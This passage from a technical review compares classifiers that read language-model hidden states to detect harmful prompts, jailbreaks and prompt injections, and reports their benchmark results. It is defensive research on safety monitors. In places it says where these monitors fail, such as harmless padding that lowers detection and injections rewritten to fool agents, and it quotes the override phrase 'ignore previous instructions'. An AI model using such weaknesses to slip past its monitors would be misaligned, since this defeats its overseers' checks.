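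For Llama-3.2-1B, SIREN kept 571 of the about 32,700 numbers in the original input at a threshold of η = 0.6, and 4,214 at η = 0.9. The table shows the average F1 at different thresholds. A threshold of 1 keeps every number with a nonzero weight.

| Model | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.6 | η = 0.8 | η = 0.9 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
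| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.1 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.7 |

The main benefit of this selection is a smaller classifier, since setting η to 1 lowered performance by at most 0.7 points. The best threshold varies between systems. *ForeSight* (2026) describes another detector with L1 selection, which performed best at a threshold of about 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. Its deeper layers more often worked best with a stronger L1 penalty, so using one penalty for all layers may be a poor choice.

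#### Weighting the layers

SIREN next gives each layer a weight based on how well its probe did on validation data:

α(ℓ) = (f(ℓ) − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here f(ℓ) is the F1 score of layer ℓ's probe, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of these scores. If three layers score 71, 75 and 79, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. The worst layer always gets a weight of 0, even if it is only slightly worse than the best.

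The input to the final classifier is the weighted concatenation:

z = [α(1)·s(1); α(2)·s(2); …; α(L)·s(L)]

The vector s(ℓ) contains the selected numbers from layer ℓ. An MLP with two or three hidden layers takes the joined vector z as input. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trained parameters.

These layer weights affect what the MLP tends to learn, because a layer with a small α starts with less influence. Apart from removing the worst layer, they don't change what the MLP can compute, because it can undo them by making its own first-layer weights larger. Standardising z after the weighting would cancel the effect on learning, so any standardisation has to come before it.

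Compared with equal weights for every layer, the method raised average F1 from 84.3 to 85.6 on Qwen3-0.6B and from 84.4 to 85.7 on Llama-3.2-1B. Much of the gain came from OpenAI Moderation, the smallest of the seven datasets, where F1 rose by 3.8 and 4.5 points. On the other datasets with published figures, it rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

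SIREN does not remove repetition between layers. It selects numbers separately in each layer, and the residual stream carries the same positions from one layer to the next, so SIREN can select the same position in many layers. Jiao and colleagues leave the overlap for the MLP to process.

#### Comparison with guard models

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on four general models and compared it with guard models built from the same four. Each cell in the table gives SIREN's macro-F1 first and the guard's second.

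| Dataset | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 81.6 / 82.0 | 80.0 / 63.3 | 83.5 / 84.9 | 83.1 / 72.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.3 / 75.9 | 92.9 / 67.5 | 91.2 / 78.3 | 92.0 / 85.3 |
| Aegis | 82.4 / 78.8 | 82.1 / 59.5 | 82.9 / 78.2 | 82.9 / 67.1 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 82.1 / 82.0 | 82.7 / 72.6 | 83.4 / 82.5 | 82.9 / 78.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 86.5 / 89.1 | 86.5 / 78.6 | 88.3 / 90.6 | 86.7 / 81.3 |
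| SafeRLHF | 91.6 / 86.9 | 92.0 / 83.3 | 93.2 / 89.2 | 92.5 / 86.2 |
| BeaverTails | 83.5 / 77.1 | 83.7 / 70.0 | 84.3 / 80.1 | 83.8 / 68.8 |
| Average | 85.6 / 81.7 | 85.7 / 70.7 | 86.7 / 83.4 | 86.3 / 77.0 |

SIREN has the higher average on all four models. The Qwen guards still beat it on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, and SIREN's largest leads are over the Llama guards.

Like Khatri and colleagues' probes, SIREN had an advantage over released guards because it trained on other examples from all seven datasets. Datasets differ in where they draw the line for harmful content, and SIREN could learn how each one was labelled. The scores also cover both prompts and responses, so they don't measure only the detection of unsafe inputs.

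Another experiment suggests that this training accounts for much of the lead. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the guards' hidden states. It averaged 87.6 on Qwen3Guard-4B and 87.1 on LlamaGuard3-8B, less than a point higher than on the corresponding general models. The guards' hidden states were therefore about as useful as those of the general models, even though the guards' own verdicts scored much lower.

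A fairer test used harmful reasoning written by other models, a kind of text absent from SIREN's training data. SIREN outperformed the guards there too, by an average of 11.2 F1 points for the largest models. Its advantage therefore extends beyond familiar datasets, but the test used model output rather than prompts.

### Learned weights for tokens and layers

SIREN sets its layer weights once, from validation scores. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) instead train a probe that computes new weights for every prompt. The probe first combines the token vectors within each layer into one summary vector, then combines the summaries into a single input for a linear classifier.

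They tried three ways of combining vectors, each time using the same method at both stages. Pooling takes the average or the maximum at each position across the vectors and has no learned parameters. A scoring gate learns how much weight to give each vector. Multi-head self-attention, which resembles the attention inside a language model, updates each vector using information from the others and then pools them. It works with compressed vectors to limit its size.

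The scoring gate calculates:

sᵢ = tanh(w·xᵢ)

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)]

v = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N

The vectors x₁ to x_N are the hidden states of N tokens at one layer in the first stage, and the layer summaries in the second. In each stage, the learned vector w gives each x a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and v is the weighted average of the x vectors.

Because the tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, this gate can give one vector at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In the earlier example, where 10 of 200 tokens carry signs of harm, the gate can raise their share of the weight from 5% to at most 28%. The gate therefore reduces dilution but can't isolate a short harmful request in a long prompt.

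The second stage takes a weighted average of the layers instead of concatenating them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average has 3,072 numbers, while concatenating the starting vectors and all 28 layers would give 89,088. Averaging also makes the final classifier less flexible. It has to apply the same weights to every layer, multiplied by that layer's share of the average, and it can't subtract one layer from another because the shares are never negative.

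The gate needs one scoring vector for the tokens at each of the 29 levels and one more for combining the levels, which makes 30 × 3,072 = 92,160 parameters before the final classifier. The table gives the total sizes for Llama-3.2-3B and the F1 scores.

| Test | Pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 3,000 | 100,000 | 35 million |
| ToxicChat, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
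| ToxicChat, GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| ToxicChat, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

Self-attention did best in every test. On WildGuardMix, it almost matched the 88.9 scored by WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters. On ToxicChat, WildGuard scored 70.8, slightly below the self-attention probe that, like WildGuard, had not been trained on that dataset.

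All three methods did much worse when the training and test data came from different datasets. The self-attention probe scored 84.5 on ToxicChat when trained on ToxicChat, but 72.9 when trained on WildGuardMix. Learned weights helped most when the datasets differed, with a gap of almost 20 points between pooling and self-attention.

These results support learned weighting but don't show that the layer weights caused the gain. Meyoyan and Del Corro changed the token stage and the layer stage together, so better token weights could explain much of it. Testing a probe with learned token weights on one good layer would help to separate the two effects.

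For ToxicChat prompts that the probe correctly flagged as toxic, the scoring gate spread most of the weight over layers 17 to 28 of 28. For non-toxic prompts that the probe passed, the gate concentrated the weight in layers 27 and 28, with a little on the starting vectors. The weights for toxic prompts that the probe missed resembled those for the non-toxic prompts.

The pattern fits the evidence that layers from about 60% of the depth onwards are useful. But a high weight doesn't prove that a layer matters, because the classifier may hardly use what the layer contributes. Removing one layer at a time and retraining the probe would test this more directly.

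For long texts, other designs process layers and tokens more closely together. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes one deception probe that joins six layers at each token and compresses the result, and another that attends over tokens and then layers. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's response as it is generated and chooses a new set of layers for each token. A small network scores every layer using the prompt and the response so far, and the detector reads the few with the highest scores, in order of depth. This selection doesn't reduce the language model's own computation, because the model still has to compute all its layers.

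## How can separate scores from several layers be combined?

A detector can score the prompt at each layer separately and then combine the scores, instead of joining the layers' hidden states. For all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the combining step takes 32 numbers as input, compared with 131,072 in the joined vector. Some detectors average the scores or learn a weight for each one, while others treat them as a curve across the model's depth.

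### Averages, maximums and learned weights

The table shows three invented prompts scored by probes at three layers. Each score is the probability that the prompt is unsafe, and every rule flags a prompt at 0.5 or above. The learned weighting gives the layers weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Prompt | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 | Average | Maximum | Learned weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
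| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43, safe | 0.9, unsafe | 0.70, unsafe |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.53, unsafe | 0.7, unsafe | 0.40, safe |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.37, safe | 0.6, unsafe | 0.36, safe |

Layer 20 gives prompt A a high score, but the other two layers score it low, so the average falls below the threshold. Taking the maximum flags prompt A, but it also flags prompt C, where no layer scores above 0.6. As with max-pooling over tokens, one mistakenly high score is enough to cause a false alarm, so the maximum needs a higher threshold than the average. A learned weighting can favour the most reliable layers, but learning the weights requires labelled prompts.

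If each score comes from a linear probe, a learned weighting has this form:

score = a₁(w₁·h(ℓ₁) + b₁) + … + aₖ(wₖ·h(ℓₖ) + bₖ)

A weighted sum of the layers' linear scores is a linear probe on the joined vector, with weights a₁w₁ for the first layer and so on. A probe trained on the joined vector could therefore make the same decisions. But the weighted sum can't match every probe on the joined vector, because it can only scale each layer's existing direction w.

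The combining step also needs to be trained on scores for prompts that the probes were not trained on. Probes are more accurate on their own training prompts than on new ones, so a combining step trained on those scores will give too much weight to the layers whose probes overfit most. One remedy is to score the training prompts by five-fold cross-validation, in which probes trained on four folds score the prompts in the fifth.

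### The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that compares each prompt with a safe and an unsafe prototype at every layer. A layer's prototypes are the averages of the last token's vector over the safe training prompts and over the unsafe ones. According to the paper, these vectors are the outputs of the feed-forward parts, the m(ℓ) terms, rather than the running sum.

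#### Mahalanobis distance

The detector measures how far a new prompt is from each prototype with the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h, μ) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the prototype, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose a vector has two unrelated numbers with standard deviations of 5 and 1. The safe prototype is (0, 0), the unsafe one is (4, 3), and a new prompt is at (5, 0.5). By ordinary distance, the prompt is 5.0 from the safe prototype and 2.7 from the unsafe one. The Mahalanobis distance first divides each difference by that number's standard deviation, which gives distances of 1.1 and 2.5, so the prompt is closer to the safe prototype. The large difference in the first number adds little to the distance because that number varies widely.

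Each layer then turns its two distances into a probability. The standard formula is:

P(unsafe) = exp(−d²_unsafe / 2) / [exp(−d²_safe / 2) + exp(−d²_unsafe / 2)]

In the example, this gives about 7%. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus signs and would favour the more distant prototype.)

Both classes share one covariance matrix, so with the standard formula each layer's classifier is a linear probe with weights Σ⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe). It differs from logistic regression only in how it computes the weights. On a single layer, the prototype method's average F1 was 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than logistic regression's on three models and 0.1 points lower on a fourth.

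#### Combining the layers

The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' probabilities, passed through a sigmoid:

score = σ(a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + … + a_L P_L)

Chrabąszcz and colleagues learn the weights with an L1 penalty, which sets many layers' weights to zero. SIREN uses the same kind of penalty to select numbers within layers. Using some of the layers gave better results than using one or all of them. The largest weights were on middle layers in Mistral, Llama and Qwen3, and on the final layers in OLMo2. But when neighbouring layers give similar scores, an L1 penalty may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily, so a zero weight doesn't show that a layer is uninformative.

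#### Results against guard models

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the detector on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight datasets, including the WildGuardMix test set. The guard model WildGuard is a fair comparison because it was also trained on WildGuardMix.

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Prototypes on OLMo2-7B | 90.2 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 |
| Prototypes on Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3 |
| Prototypes on Mistral-7B | 87.6 |
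| Prototypes on Qwen3-8B | 86.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 73.1 |

Among models of this size, only the OLMo2 version beat WildGuard, and almost two-thirds of its lead came from ToxicChat. Moving to a larger model raised F1 to 90.5 for Llama (70 billion parameters) but left it at 90.2 for OLMo2 (32 billion parameters).

These averages are easier to reach than they look. Two of the eight datasets contain only harmful prompts, so flagging every prompt as harmful gives a perfect F1 on both. On WildJailbreak's test set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 safe ones, it gives an F1 of 95.0, slightly above the Llama version's 94.7. Its average over all eight datasets would be about 71.

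The false positive rate averaged about 1% over seven harmless datasets, which included many school maths problems and exam questions. The Llama version flagged 3.9% of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. A version built on a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning flagged 51% of the exam questions, so the false positive rate needs checking on every new model.

Errors on WildGuardMix also varied by type of harm. The share of examples that the detector misclassified with all four models was 24% for social stereotypes, 19% for sexual content, 17% for fraud and other illegal activities, and zero for cyberattacks and violence.

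In a test of the whole system, refusing every flagged prompt cut the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 36% to 16% on Llama and from 78% to 16% on Mistral. The share of harmless prompts refused rose from 2.5% to 5.9% on Llama and from 1.9% to 6.2% on Mistral.

#### Distance or layers?

The next table separates the effect of the distance measure from the effect of using several layers.

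| Distance | Layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Last | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Ordinary | Several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

Most of the gain comes from switching to the Mahalanobis distance, which added 5.8 to 10.4 points with only the last layer. Adding the other layers then gained another 0.6 to 3.4 points. Some of this smaller gain may come from access to a better layer rather than from combining several, because the comparison starts from the last layer, which is often not the best one when layers are tested individually.

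### SALLIE

SALLIE scores each layer by looking up similar examples. It stores the last token's hidden states for about 44,000 safe and 20,000 malicious training inputs, both text and images. For a new input, it finds the k stored states at each layer with the highest cosine similarity and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of neighbouring layers:

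score = (1/|R|) × Σ (malicious neighbours at layer ℓ) / k

The sum runs over the layers in the range R, where |R| is the number of layers. Suppose k is 5 and the input has 4, 5 and 2 malicious neighbours at the three layers in R. The malicious shares are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4, and their average is 0.73. With the threshold of 0.65 that Azov and colleagues chose for text on Phi-3.5, SALLIE would flag the input.

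An optional first step compresses the hidden states with principal component analysis. Azov and colleagues chose the compression, k, the layer range and the threshold separately for each model and for text and images, keeping the false positive rate on validation data at or below 0.1%. For text on Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, this procedure selected the first half of the layers. Most probes work best on later layers. The difference may be because a probe can ignore irrelevant directions, while cosine similarity uses them all.

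#### Results on jailbreaks and prompt injections

The table compares SALLIE on three models against RCS-KCD, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses one layer and a learned projection, and against two chat models prompted to judge the inputs.

| Detector | Text jailbreaks caught | Text injections caught | Image jailbreaks caught | Image injections caught | Safe text flagged | Safe images flagged |
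|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 80% | 75% | 76% | 68% | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 61% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 70% | 24% | 0% | 41% | 0.2% | 0% |
| RCS-KCD, Phi-3.5 | 83% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 32% | 9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 96% | 92% | 62% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 93% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 0% | 0.2% |

The chat models did better than SALLIE on Phi-3.5 on text, but worse on images. RCS-KCD has a higher overall F1 than SALLIE on Phi-3.5 (0.91 against 0.87), but it flags a third of safe text. The 313 text "jailbreaks" come from StrongREJECT, which has exactly 313 forbidden questions, so they are probably plain harmful requests rather than disguised ones.

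Averages also hide failures on particular attacks. With Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99% of the image injections from one benchmark and none of the 140 from another, Astra. With Phi-3.5, it caught every injection from both.

The 0.1% limit on false positives did not hold on the test data, where SALLIE on Gemma-3 flagged 6% of safe text. A mismatch in the data helps explain this: about 98% of the safe text prompts in the validation set were exam questions from one benchmark, MMLU, while the safe test prompts came from reading questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. The text validation set also had no prompt injections, so it could not be used to find settings that would catch them.

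Azov and colleagues first used one configuration for all models, then adjusted only the threshold. This raised F1 for Phi-3.5 on images from 0.50 to 0.99, higher than the 0.96 from a full search over the settings. For Gemma-4, which they had not used to choose the configuration, it raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.98 on images and from 0.62 to 0.79 on text.

The experiments don't show whether averaging over layers beats the best single layer. Azov and colleagues tried no range narrower than a quarter of the model's layers, and RCS-KCD differs from SALLIE in more than the number of layers.

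### Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics

An alternative to a weighted sum is to plot the scores against depth and describe the curve. The workshop paper *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports that the curve rises steadily for harmful prompts and stays flat or wavers for harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores of harmful prompts were near zero until about layer 8 of 32 and usually reached at least 0.4 in the late layers.

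Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector, HERALD, computes a score for each layer, which is the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and that layer's harm direction. The harm direction is Σ⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe), the same formula as for the prototype detector's weights. HERALD then summarizes the curve of scores across layers with seven numbers, including the final score, the average score and the layer where the score first passes a set level. An MLP with 32 hidden units classifies the input from these numbers.

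They added the features one at a time. The table shows F1 on OLMo2-7B, both averaged over the eight datasets that Chrabąszcz and colleagues used and for WildJailbreak alone.

| Features | Average F1 | WildJailbreak F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final value only | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| + average over layers | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| + total rise | 88.5 | 97.1 |
| + share of steps that rise | 88.9 | 97.6 |
| + curvature | 89.1 | 97.9 |
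| + layer where the rise begins | 89.3 | 98.4 |

The final value accounts for most of the performance, and the other features add 1.5 points. A detector that used only the best single layer, chosen with hindsight, scored 88.5, which is 0.8 points below the detector that used the whole curve.

Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that the curve helps most with jailbreaks because the intent of these prompts becomes clear gradually. But the curve follows the last token across layers, not the prompt from word to word, and the last token can attend to the whole prompt from the first layer on. A request that becomes clear only late in the text therefore need not produce a gradual rise across layers.

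The paper doesn't name the guard models it compares against, so that comparison is hard to use. Replacing the harm directions with random ones still gave an F1 of 77 to 80, another sign that high averages on these datasets are easy to get. The prototype detector, trained on the same dataset, scored 0.9 to 2.0 points higher than HERALD on all four models. The two papers may calculate F1 differently, but the comparison gives no sign that using the curve's shape works better than using a weighted sum.

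In one experiment, adding 200 harmless tokens after each jailbreak lowered F1 on Llama from 86.3 to 81.5. Using the highest score at any layer instead of the usual features gave an F1 of 85.9 without the padding and 83.8 with it. This method may therefore help where attackers are likely to pad their prompts.

### Geometry-Lite

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, took the curve apart more systematically, on nine chat models and seven safety benchmarks. They calculated three scores at every layer, which they call margins. All three are positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side:

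- the ordinary distance to the unsafe average minus the distance to the safe average;
- the average cosine distance to the eight nearest unsafe training prompts minus the distance to the eight nearest safe ones;
- the score of a linear probe.

Each margin produces a curve, and Geometry-Lite summarises each curve with 13 numbers. Seven describe its level, two describe its movement towards the unsafe side, and four describe its shape. A logistic regression then classifies the input using all 39 numbers from the three curves.

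Suppose a prompt has margins of 1, 0.5, −1, −2 and −1.5 at five layers. Its level features include the final margin (−1.5), the lowest margin (−2) and the share of layers with margins below zero (60%). The downward steps are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so its total movement towards the unsafe side is 3. One shape feature is the layer where the curve first crosses zero (layer 3).

#### Low false positive rates

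Sim and Park compared Geometry-Lite with the best single-layer probe and with simpler combinations that learn one weight per layer. The last column of the table shows results on benchmarks left out of training, averaged over all seven.

| Detector | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 3% | Recall at 5% | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 34.1% | 56.4% | 68.7% | 0.842 |
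| Weighted class-mean scores | 0.911 | 28.0% | 46.6% | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| Weighted linear scores | 0.954 | 38.5% | 64.1% | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 75.0% | 0.898 |

Combining scores from several layers raised AUROC by 0.014 over the best single layer and raised recall by 8 points at a 3% false positive rate. A plain weighted sum of linear scores gives nearly all of the AUROC gain without describing the curve.

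The advantage disappears on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Sim and Park had marked as difficult before comparing methods. Recall at 1% false positives on these datasets was 20.0% for the best single layer, 18.7% for the weighted linear scores and 20.6% for Geometry-Lite. These differences are much smaller than the spread between models and repeated runs.

#### Which features helped

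The level of the curve mattered most. On familiar benchmarks, the level features alone had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.900 for movement and 0.851 for shape. On the three difficult benchmarks, when Sim and Park left them out of training, the level features detected 29.8% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false positive rate. Adding movement raised this to 30.4%, and adding shape as well lowered it to 29.1%. One of the level features is the net change from the first layer to the last, so they also capture some movement. The result still agrees with HERALD's, where the final value alone nearly matched the full set of features.

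The choice of margin made a bigger difference on new data.

| Margin | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, all new benchmarks | AUROC, difficult new benchmarks | Recall at 5% false positives, difficult new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

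The crudest margin, which uses class averages, was the worst on familiar data and the best on the difficult new benchmarks. Sim and Park checked this by measuring the gap between safe and unsafe scores relative to their spread. For linear probes, this relative gap on new benchmarks averaged 43% of its size on the training data, and 31% on the difficult ones. For class averages, the corresponding figures were 121% and 95%.

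Some of the linear probes' drop is probably ordinary overfitting, because their starting scores were measured on the prompts used to train them. Sim and Park also kept the penalty setting C at 1, while Shire and Kim found that values hundreds of times smaller, meaning much stronger penalties, worked best for their probes. A stronger penalty might reduce the drop.

The prototype detector's results are also evidence against relying on plain averages. Seven of its eight test datasets were absent from training, and on those seven, Mahalanobis distance did much better than ordinary distance. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because one reports F1 and the other AUROC. A sensible approach is to compare the recall of both kinds of score at a strict threshold on datasets left out of training.

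### AlignTree

A decision tree can apply a rule that a weighted sum can't, such as "flag the prompt if exactly one of layers 8 and 20 scores high". *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 50 trees that are each at most six splits deep.

The forest uses two kinds of score. The first measures how far the last token's hidden state points along a single refusal direction at every layer. The second comes from support vector machines, classifiers that can learn curved boundaries, trained at eight token positions in every layer. For a model with L layers, Goren and colleagues kept the L/2 most accurate of these classifiers. They used five-fold cross-validation so that the forest trained on scores for examples the classifiers had not seen.

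On requests for malware, AlignTree cut the share of successful attacks from 91% to 4% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 24% to 10% on Gemma-3-12B. On PromptInject, a set of injections with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", it cut the share only from 50% to 41% on Qwen and from 50% to 40% on Gemma, but from 43% to 18% on Llama-3.1-8B. AlignTree refused no more harmless questions than the models did on their own.

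On Qwen, 4% of malware requests succeeded with curved boundaries and 61% with linear ones. But on Gemma, the linear version did slightly better on malware and much better on PromptInject. Goren and colleagues did not test a weighted sum of the same scores, so it is unknown how much the forest itself contributed.

### Compared with joined vectors

#### Data needs

Combining scores takes few labelled prompts because the second step learns perhaps 32 weights instead of 131,072. The prototype detector on Llama reached an F1 of 82.7 with 100 training examples and 86.2 with 1,000, close to its 88.1 with the full set. The first step is harder because it can involve estimating a covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 numbers. When Mohammad and Bayazıt used this matrix without stabilising it, F1 on Llama fell from 86.3 to 61.3. SALLIE has no weights to learn, but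 it has to store its training vectors. Its text configuration for Phi-3.5 uses 512 numbers at each of 16 layers and needs about a gigabyte at two bytes per number.

#### Interpretability

Separate scores are also easier to inspect than the per-layer terms of a joined linear probe, where one term may only correct another. An operator can log the scores and see which layers flagged a prompt, and a nearest-neighbour detector can show the stored examples behind its decision. However, per-layer scores only show where a classifier can find a label, not where the model computes whether a request is harmful.

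#### Interactions between layers

Combining separate scores requires each layer to be informative on its own. A probe trained on two layers' joined hidden states, by contrast, can use the difference between them. If that difference is the only sign of an attack, and other variation hides it in each state, separate probes on the two layers would both perform near chance. A weighting, curve or forest applied to their scores could not recover the lost information.

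How often this happens in practice is unclear, but one of Sim and Park's comparisons suggests that the loss can be small. They trained a recurrent neural network on the full vectors of change from each layer to the next, which lets it use interactions that separate scores lose. Its AUROC on familiar benchmarks was 0.945, compared with 0.954 for the weighted linear scores. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.889. Joining vectors can also make a probe worse. When Dong and colleagues joined three adjacent layers, their linear injection probe's average AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.956.

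## Do more layers, or an MLP, beat a linear probe on one layer?

Reading several layers often improves a detector, but the gain is usually small and depends on plenty of labelled prompts. There is less evidence for replacing the linear probe with an MLP. Many comparisons change the tokens, the training method or the number of classifiers along with the layers, so it is hard to tell what caused a gain.

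### Anthropic's all-layer probe

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results for using more layers. It trains a linear probe on the joined hidden states of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The probe scores every token of the prompt and the reply. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average these scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token is unlikely to cause a false alarm.

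Each training label applies to a whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may start with harmless text. To deal with this, they multiply the loss at each position by a weight:

weight_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄)

Here z̄_t is the averaged score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. If the averaged scores at three positions are −2, 0 and 3, the weights are 0.006, 0.047 and 0.947. Almost all the loss comes from the highest-scoring position, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score without adding much to the loss. In a safe exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm.

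The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to jailbreak a model. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe. Probes that used fewer layers always did worse.

This is useful evidence because the experiment tested the number of layers, not the choice of tokens or loss. It doesn't establish how much performance a well-chosen single layer would lose, since that depends on which layers the smaller sets contained. The averaging and the weighted loss also reduced successful attacks, so the extra layers don't explain all of the probe's performance. Because the probe also reads the reply, the result may not apply to a detector that reads only the last token of the prompt.

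### TACIT's multi-layer version

Jiao and Anderson built three versions of TACIT, their detector for harmful agent records. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over six benchmarks. In the last two columns, each benchmark was left out of training when it was used for testing.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, new benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer probe | 80.7 | 81.6 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
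| Ensemble of probes | 85.4 | 85.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| Multi-layer | 86.2 | 85.4 | 65.7 | 63.5 |

The multi-layer version beats the single-layer probe by 5.5 points on Qwen, but the two also use different classifiers and thresholds. The single-layer version is one logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5. The multi-layer version selects informative values from each layer and joins them, much as SIREN does. It then averages several classifiers built this way, which can be linear or MLPs, and uses a threshold chosen in validation.

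The ensemble is a closer comparison because it also averages several classifiers. The multi-layer version leads it by 0.8 points on Qwen and 0.3 on Llama, well within the 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.7 points around each score. On new benchmarks, the multi-layer version leads by 2.4 and 1.3 points, with intervals of about ±1. But the ensemble can include probes from different layers, so we can't tell from it how well averaging alone would work on one layer.

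Two other results suggest that reading many layers has limited benefit. On Qwen, a multi-layer version that stopped at layer 22 of 36 still scored 85.3, so the last 14 layers added less than a point. When Jiao and Anderson first fine-tuned the language models to label agent records, the multi-layer version's lead over the single-layer probe fell to 2.2 points on Qwen and 1.6 on Llama. Fine-tuning may have concentrated most of the useful information in one layer.

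### Where one layer is enough

Dong and colleagues got strong results from single layers when studying prompt injections. They recorded AI agents working in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments that includes banking and travel tasks. They varied the agent's instructions, the environment and the attack, which gave 92 combinations. They trained on eight combinations and tested on 16 that shared none of the three elements with the training set.

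On GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, a probe on the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.949. Training on one combination instead of eight lowered this only to 0.944. Scores this high leave little room for extra layers to help, and joining three adjacent layers slightly lowered the average.

The best layer was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Within a model, several neighbouring layers usually carried the signal, so joining neighbours adds little. Joining layers spread across the model would make it less important to find the best one.

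The single-layer probes also did well on injections that another language model had rewritten until they fooled the agent, with AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. The injections were rewritten only to fool the agent, so an attacker who could also test them against the probe might evade it more often.

Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, found that a linear classifier on one layer of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could be enough to detect unsafe inputs. The classifier had 897 parameters and reached an F1 of 0.95 on harmful content and 0.98 on prompt injections. It outperformed GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, after 15 training examples on harmful content and 55 on injections. Middle layers usually did better than the last one.

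The harmful-content test was probably easy, though. All the unsafe prompts came from SALAD and all the safe ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so a classifier could score well just by telling the two datasets apart. One layer already scored 0.95, so the test can't show whether more layers would help on harder prompts.

### Scaling laws for probes

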